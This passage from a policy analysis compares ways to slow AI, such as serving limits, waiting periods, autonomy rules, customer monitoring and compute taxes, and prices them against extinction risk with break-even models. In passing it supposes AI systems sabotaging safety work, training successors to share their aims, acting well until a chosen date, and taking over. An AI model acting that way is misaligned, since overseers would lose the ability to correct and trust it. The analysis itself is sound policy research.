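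Reallocation and a serving limit also differ in their strategic effects. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow research because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Part of the advantage of having more compute is being able to run more AI workers across the economy and, if needed, the armed forces. Reallocation would preserve that benefit, while a serving limit that applied only to American companies would reduce it.

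### Making new models wait

Governments could instead restrict what a company does with its newest model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes a "speed limit" as one of five principles for legislation, though he still opposes a pause. Under this limit, nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

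Anthropic will try a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate and compares the wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

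The modelled delays are short. Full automation of AI research arrives later by no more than about the length of one wait. Later milestones slip further, because each slower generation also holds back the next:

| Wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
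| 60 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 months later | 126 days later |
| 90 days | About 2 months later | About 5 months later | No estimate |

The first two columns of delays come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland gives a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days and stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They explain that a company can continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures use models from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Amodei argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but waits of this length would not add that much time.

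Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks but continued other research. This separate measure has a much smaller effect. Lifland reports that, according to the AI Futures Project's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

Lifland and colleagues suggested a longer wait, letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow research and also delay when an AI system could sabotage safety work or train its successor to share its own aims. A cap on research compute alone would not cause that second delay, since a company could still use its newest model on the chips it had left.

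*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that caps on research compute are about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, and that the two would work best together. The cap would slow research immediately, and the lag would matter more later.

If an AI company's researchers must wait to use a new model, customers lose little at first because they can use it in the meantime. Enforcing the wait is harder because the company might secretly run the model on chips that nobody monitors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that the rule would also need audited records of compute. Another AI company could also buy access to the model and use it for research, unless the seller checked how its customers used it.

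### Rules on autonomy

Other measures focus on how people use AI. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research proposes regulating agents by how long they act without a person's involvement. Osogami argues that developers can spot and exclude individual harmful actions, but cannot be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of them is safe. In the simplest version, an agent could take T steps in a row only after experience had shown that sequences of T − 1 steps carried very low risk.

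Osogami considers inference compute a poor measure of this danger because an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, and several people can run copies of the same agent in parallel without knowing about one another. Agents that keep learning also make training and inference harder to tell apart. The 2026 break-ins support looking at behaviour, since six test runs used almost no compute.

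This rule addresses the risk of an agent pursuing a harmful plan over many steps, but it requires human attention. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing every hundred, the reviews take 100 minutes a day. One person could supervise about five agents, so 300 million agents would need more than 60 million reviewers. The rule could therefore limit the number of agents more than most proposed caps on compute would, while keeping some people in work.

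This measure's main weakness is that past behaviour may not predict future behaviour. Osogami acknowledges that an agent might behave well until a chosen date, in which case a record of safe shorter sequences would be little evidence that longer ones are safe. Companies could also pack many steps into one program and count it as a single action, and tired reviewers might approve everything.

### Customer checks and monitoring

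To reduce misuse, companies could verify who their customers are, watch for dangerous requests and cut off offenders. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI while it is running. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, although that does not mean they are reliable enough for regulation. A second person checked seven of Ansari's ratings, agreeing on five and differing by one point on the other two.

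These checks let ordinary customers keep using AI at close to the old price. In Larsen and Dean's example, misuse monitors use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does. But customers lose some privacy, because checking individual requests reveals far more about people than checking a training run does. Some organisations require AI companies to keep no transcripts of their conversations, which limits what auditors can review later.

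The cheaper measures mainly fail to cover AI that runs outside the companies' control. Anyone with an open model can retrain it to remove its built-in safeguards, and a state running its own models can ignore the rules. Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state. Identity checks also do little against an attacker with a stolen account. But for fraud and hacking through commercial services, checks can single out suspected offenders, while a serving limit also raises the price of AI for their victims.

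### Taxes and permits on compute

A tax on running AI is the measure most like a serving limit, because it also raises the price of use. Its main purpose is to limit job losses. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a flat tax on tokens would do little about misaligned AI, because that danger comes more from capability than from wide use. A flat tax would also fall on tools that help workers. The essay therefore proposes a tax that rises with a model's capability, if evidence shows that more capable models replace more people.

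Compared with a cap, a tax puts a known limit on the added cost of each use, raises money for displaced workers and lets the most valuable uses continue. But it does not guarantee any particular reduction, and it restrains use less as people become willing to pay more. Companies could avoid it by running open models themselves. Regulators would also need a reliable way to rank models by capability. Even then, the tax might not protect the routine jobs most exposed to AI, since a cheap, lightly taxed model may be able to do them.

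Permits can have still other aims. The scheme in Bornstein and Bedi is meant to reduce emissions and help academics and smaller companies by rewarding efficient use of compute. Existing emissions markets most often hand out free permits according to output and a benchmark for efficiency:

permits = output × benchmark × assistance factor

The assistance factor lets a regulator give more permits to some companies, such as those using clean energy. If regulators applied this formula to AI, a company that answered twice as many questions would receive twice as many permits. This would encourage the company to use less compute per answer, but it would not limit how many answers the company sold, and so would not limit the number of agents. A fixed total of permits would limit the number of agents, but it would cost customers about as much as any other serving limit.

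A tax on electricity would be even milder. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal for 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour at data centres. If an H100 and its cooling drew one kilowatt continuously, the tax would cost about $2,300 over five years, less than a tenth of the chip's price. It might cut some waste and emissions, but it would hardly slow automation.

### Measures and the risks they address

| Measure | Rapid AI research | Agents acting against people's wishes | Fast automation and lost influence | Misuse at scale | Growing chip stock |
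|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on customer serving alone | Could make it worse | Fewer copies, no safer individually | Slows it if the cap is tight | Raises costs for attackers and defenders | Little effect |
| Research capped at 15% of compute | Delays it by perhaps a year | More time to prepare, more copies in use | Speeds the spread of existing models | Later arrival of stronger tools, cheaper use of current ones | No direct limit |
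| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Delays it by months | More time for tests before new models do research | Small delay | Little effect | No effect |
| Limits on autonomy | Slows it if research agents are covered | Main target | Slows it by requiring human review | Helps only where users obey the rule | No effect |
| Customer checks and monitoring | Little effect | May catch some failures | No effect | Main target, weak for open models and states | No effect |
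| Tax on running capable models | Indirect effect through revenue | May reduce copies | Main target, may miss routine work | Small rise in attackers' costs | Might reduce purchases |
| Permits that reward efficiency | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect unless the total is fixed | Little effect | Little effect unless the total is fixed |

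## How advocates and critics price the exchange

A government that already restricts training or research should add a serving limit only if the added safety is worth more than the added cost. Economists make such comparisons by putting a money value on small changes in the chance of death. The formal models of AI risk make this comparison for delay or for spending in general, not for a serving limit, but they provide most of the inputs for a rough calculation.

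### The break-even risk reduction

A serving limit is worth adding if

Δp × V > C

Here Δp is the additional fall in the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, V is the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, and C is the additional cost of the limit. If a training ban cuts the risk from 10% to 4%, and adding a serving limit cuts it to 3.8%, then Δp for the serving limit is 0.2 percentage points, not 6.2.

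The break-even risk reduction is the value of Δp at which the two sides are equal. For an average person it is

Δp = (share of GDP lost × years × GDP per person) / value of a life

The value of a life here is the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

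Suppose a limit costs 3% of world GDP a year for five years, GDP is $14,000 per person, and a life is worth $1.5 million. The limit then costs each person $2,100, and it breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.14 percentage points, or about one chance in 700.

American figures give nearly the same answer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) puts US GDP at about $85,000 per person and notes that government agencies value a life at around $10 million. On these figures, the limit would cost each American $12,750 and break even if it reduced the risk by 0.13 percentage points. The two results are close because both calculations value a life at a little over 100 years of average income.

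The 3% figure is an assumption, somewhat below the upper limit of about 4% of GDP estimated earlier under a mid-range forecast of AI's effects. The table shows the American example with one input changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even fall in risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 points |
| Limit costs 1% of GDP a year | 0.04 points |
| Limit costs 16% of GDP a year | 0.68 points |
| Limit lasts ten years | 0.26 points |
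| A life is worth $5 million | 0.26 points |
| A life is worth $15 million | 0.09 points |
| The catastrophe would come in ten years | 0.19 points |

The 16% is half of what AI adds to GDP by 2030 in the most extreme forecast described earlier. The last row follows Jones's method. A 40-year-old American with 40 years to live will have 30 left in ten years, so the $10 million falls to $7.5 million, and discounting by 1% a year reduces it to $6.8 million.

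Besides its economic costs, a limit might delay medical treatments. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If a five-year limit held back treatments that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, about 3 million people would die, and the break-even figure would rise by 0.04 points. If the treatments would have prevented 10% of deaths, it would rise by 0.4 points, to roughly four times its original level. The money value placed on a life doesn't affect this increase, because lives are on both sides of the comparison.

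The smaller addition is more likely for a limit that lasts only a few years. Bostrom doubts that even AI close to superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because many new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people around the world. A limit could still postpone treatments that would have arrived after it ended. Governments could reduce these delays by exempting medical research, if they could tell it apart from other uses of compute.

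### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long society should keep using an AI that greatly speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. The working-paper version, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with a simple case. Each year of use raises consumption by g, say 10%, and brings a probability δ of ending the world. Society should continue as long as

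δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and adds 10%, so society should go on. If δ is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop at once.

As people get richer, v rises, because they care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive to enjoy what they have. They should stop once v reaches g/δ. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If γ is 2 or more, satisfaction has an upper limit, however much people consume.

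| γ | Years of use if δ is 1% | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction | Years of use if δ is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

With γ at 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the greatest possible satisfaction, so by the model's formula even unlimited consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. But Jones finds that large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

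By the same condition, a serving limit that permanently lowered consumption by 3% would have to reduce the risk by 3% / 6, or 0.5 percentage points, to break even. That is about four times the break-even reduction for losing 3% of GDP for only five years. The required reduction therefore depends heavily on whether the economy catches up after a limit ends.

Jones chose the 1% and 2% risks only to illustrate the trade-off, and the model does not include safety gains from research done while waiting. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *'The AI Dilemma'* to ask how long society should pause. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the corrected results show that some pause is optimal for certain inputs for which the original results showed none.

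### How much to spend on safety

In Jones's 2025 paper, society has already decided to develop AI and must choose how much income to give up to make it safer. People spend a share s of their income for some years, after which the catastrophe either happens or does not. The best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. An American's remaining life is worth about $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Multiplying 180 by an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1% gives 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income to reduce the risk.

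The full model gives much larger figures. In its main case the risk is 1%, unlimited spending could eliminate half of it, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if unlimited spending could eliminate only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The average share was 8.1%, but in a third of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

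These results look too high by the break-even test. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. In the model, each life is worth about 120 years of GDP per person by the time the catastrophe would happen, so that reduction is worth only 0.4 years of GDP. The model appears to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one of them. If it counted all ten years of lost consumption, the best level of spending in the main case would be zero, and spending 15.8% would be justified only at a risk of 10%, rather than 1%.

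Jones's simpler estimate avoids this problem. Eliminating a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person, or roughly 5% of GDP a year for two decades. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he sees little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

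The value of a serving limit depends crucially on how much it would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. The $100,000 figure is an estimate of what removing the risk would be worth, and is no evidence that making AI scarce would remove it.

### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's paper has the most favourable results for going ahead. It compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and counts only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as

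(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Waiting can be better than either choice, because safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. The best time to wait is

t = (1 / r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. Bostrom sets the yearly chance of death at 1 in 40 before the launch (m₀) and 1 in 1,400 after it (m₁). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should not wait.

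The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The third column discounts future years of life by 3% a year, and the fourth also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life today.

| Risk if launched today | Best wait | With discounting | With discounting and a better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
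| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in this table because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life but hardly changes the weight given to the danger of dying soon. If life after the launch would be much better than life today, discounting can instead shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

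In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. Bostrom therefore often recommends finishing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. For example, if such a system were five years away and today's risk were 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years in two of the paper's scenarios.

Bostrom's formula overstates the risk reduction needed to justify a short delay because it assumes too high a death rate. When the risk is 20%, the formula requires a one-year delay to lower it by about 1.9 percentage points, assuming that one person in 40 dies each year. People have about 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come late in that period. At 170,000 deaths a day, the current rate is closer to one in 130, so a one-year delay would need to lower the risk by only about half a percentage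 point.

A training ban, rather than a serving limit, would cause most of this loss. If governments had already banned training superintelligence, capping the use of existing models would further delay its benefits only by slowing the research that must come before it. Bostrom warns that the analysis does not imply support for any particular policy.

### What advocates' probabilities imply

People who propose limits generally assume a much higher risk than the 1% in Jones's main case. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. Rodriguez and Cox report that he cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, which amounts to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but considers every alternative worse. Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20%.

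The 15% matters for deciding whether governments should adopt Plan A, and the 5–20% for deciding whether campaigning for it is a good use of effort. If the plan would lower the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 15%, governments should adopt it even at enormous cost, however unlikely they are to do so. A campaign that made adoption one percentage point more likely would then reduce the overall risk by 0.35 percentage points.

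The fall from 50% to 15% would also result from the whole plan, including its limits on research, transparency rules and inspections. Neither number shows how much the cap on chips contributes. One of the first measures Kokotajlo would take is to require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, so his estimate of the danger is not an argument for capping customer use now.

High estimates of risk make the break-even test easier to pass. The next table shows what share of the remaining risk a serving limit would have to remove to justify a cost of 3% of American GDP for five years.

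| Chance of catastrophe with the other measures in place | Share of it that a serving limit must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | More than all of it |
| 1% | 13% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 15% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.3% |

Many AI researchers' estimates fall in the middle of this table. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Scher and colleagues cite higher figures from prominent individuals. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited scientists, gave a 20% chance of catastrophe in 2023, and Dario Amodei has given 10% to 25%. These estimates cover all risk from AI, so they belong in the first column only if training bans and other measures would not reduce it.

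Someone who expected a 15% risk to remain could support a limit on deployment compute that removed less than a hundredth of that risk. But a reduction that small is hard to distinguish from no effect or a slight increase in risk. The smaller the reduction needed to justify the limit, the more the case for it depends on whether it reduces or increases risk, and a high estimate of the total risk is not evidence either way.

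### Why MIRI accepts large costs

Scher and colleagues at MIRI consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They argue that societies routinely take strict precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, compared with eight for a risk that is a hundred times less likely and would kill a million times fewer people.

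The second part of their argument is about uncertainty. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and people could not recover from a takeover by superintelligence. Governments can later relax a limit that proves too strict, although some benefits will have been lost, but they may have no chance to correct one that proves too loose. The team also doubts that a short pause would be long enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

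Scher and colleagues admit their treaty would have serious drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI abilities, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some of the controls could help an authoritarian government. They still think racing towards superintelligence would be worse.

Their reasoning does not automatically extend to a limit on deployment compute. They would leave existing models running to keep the benefits, and they say that world leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. A 10% chance of extinction may justify a very expensive treaty, but adding a limit on deployment compute to that treaty would need its own justification.

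### The critics' case

Opponents of a pause begin with the value of getting AI's benefits sooner. If a cure for cancer arrives in 15 years instead of 5, people suffer and die in the ten years between. One opponent would reject a five-year delay to AI that lowered the risk of extinction by only 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting a delay that lowered it by 10 percentage points.

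In a world of 8 billion people, a fall of 0.001 points would save 80,000 expected lives, fewer than the number of people who die in half a day. About 310 million people will die during the five years. Even a limit that delayed no medicine but cost 3% of GDP for those five years would need a fall of about 0.13 points, 130 times as large, to break even. A fall of 10 points would save 800 million expected lives. The critic finds that implausible, while some supporters of a pause expect five years to achieve at least that much.

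Another critic compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but most later progress depended on it. If AI can replace human workers, simple growth models predict that economies will grow at least ten times as fast. AI would then produce nearly all growth, and stopping AI would be close to stopping technological progress.

This comparison counts more heavily against a serving limit than against a training ban. If governments in 1880 had banned new generator designs, people could still have lit their cities using existing designs. A cap on electricity generation would have prevented that. The comparison is weaker as an argument about safety, because nobody had reason to think that electricity might kill everyone. It mainly shows how large the cost could be if a temporary limit became permanent.

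Séb Krier prefers the trial and error that societies have usually relied on, with precautions for a few narrow dangers such as biological weapons. In the passages quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he argues that researchers learn about safety by developing the technology, and that a pause at GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would have left the world far worse off. He also objects on political grounds, partly because he thinks states rather than companies made most of the horrors of the past possible.

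Plan A replies that ten extra years would leave more room for trial and error, and that the US government already has great power over AI companies. One author, responding to a reader, grants that the plan gives governments a larger role in AI, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to use that role badly.

Krier also doubts that the American economy will grow by 50% in 2032. As with Acemoglu's low forecast, slower growth would make a limit cheaper but also less useful. A critic who expects slower growth should therefore object more to the limit's small benefit than to its cost.

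In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan prefer making society more resilient and reforming its institutions. If better defences against cyberattacks, for example, removed most of the harm a serving limit could prevent, adding the limit would bring little further benefit for its cost.

### If a limit raises the risk

A serving limit could also increase the danger, for example if companies took the chips it left idle and used them for research. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, and several apply to a serving limit. Work might move to secret programmes or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift AI towards military uses. Enforcement could require a powerful control apparatus. A recession could make people more hostile to one another, and a temporary measure could become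 permanent.

The break-even test can include this possibility. If q is the probability that a limit helps, then

Δp = q × fall if it helps − (1 − q) × rise if it harms

Suppose the limit would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points if it worked and raise it by 0.5 points if it backfired. With a 70% chance that it works, the expected reduction is 0.2 points, enough to justify a cost of 3% of GDP for five years. With a 60% chance, the expected reduction is 0.1 points, which is too small to justify that cost. Two people could therefore agree on everything else and reach opposite conclusions because one was slightly more confident that governments would design the limit well.

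### Facts and values

Advocates and critics disagree mostly about facts. A fall in risk of 10 percentage points is 10,000 times as large as one of 0.001 points, while raising the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million changes the break-even figure only threefold. For the critic who would reject a delay that achieves the smaller reduction but consider one that achieves the larger, the evidence that matters is how much risk a limit removes.

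Other factual questions include how much growth a limit would prevent, whether the economy would catch up afterwards, and how soon AI could save lives through medicine. Researchers can study some of these before any limit exists, for instance by measuring how much compute medical research uses or how companies reallocate chips during a shortage.

The value judgement that most affects the result is how much weight to give future generations. Jones leaves them out of his main case. In another case, he adds one future generation the size of today's population and counts each of its lives as worth twice the remaining life of an average person today. That triples the value of avoiding extinction, so the break-even figure in the American example would fall to 0.04 points.

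In 2003, Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian who counted all possible future people should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. His 2026 paper counts only people alive today and often recommends no delay.

People also disagree about whose interests deserve extra weight. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait, and that giving priority to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay. In Jones's model, people with low incomes would likewise accept more risk for higher consumption. People who think years of life after about 70 add little would favour a longer delay, though Bostrom rejects that view of later life. The critic who made the comparison with electricity argues that people who value the lives of future AI systems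 as much as human ones may not see human extinction as the end of everything that matters.

Age does not settle the matter. Olle Häggström is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before he reaches 65. In *full speed ahead*, he calls the accelerationist position he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. His objection could reflect a different estimate of the danger, different values, or both.

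The value of extra consumption is partly a matter of fact and partly one of judgement. Economists can estimate γ from people's behaviour, but choices about ordinary risks may be a poor guide to valuing extinction risk or incomes 55 times today's.

For someone who gives full weight to all future generations, the economic cost of a serving limit hardly matters, because even a tiny change in the risk of extinction would outweigh it. The decision then depends on the factual question of whether the limit would raise or lower that risk.
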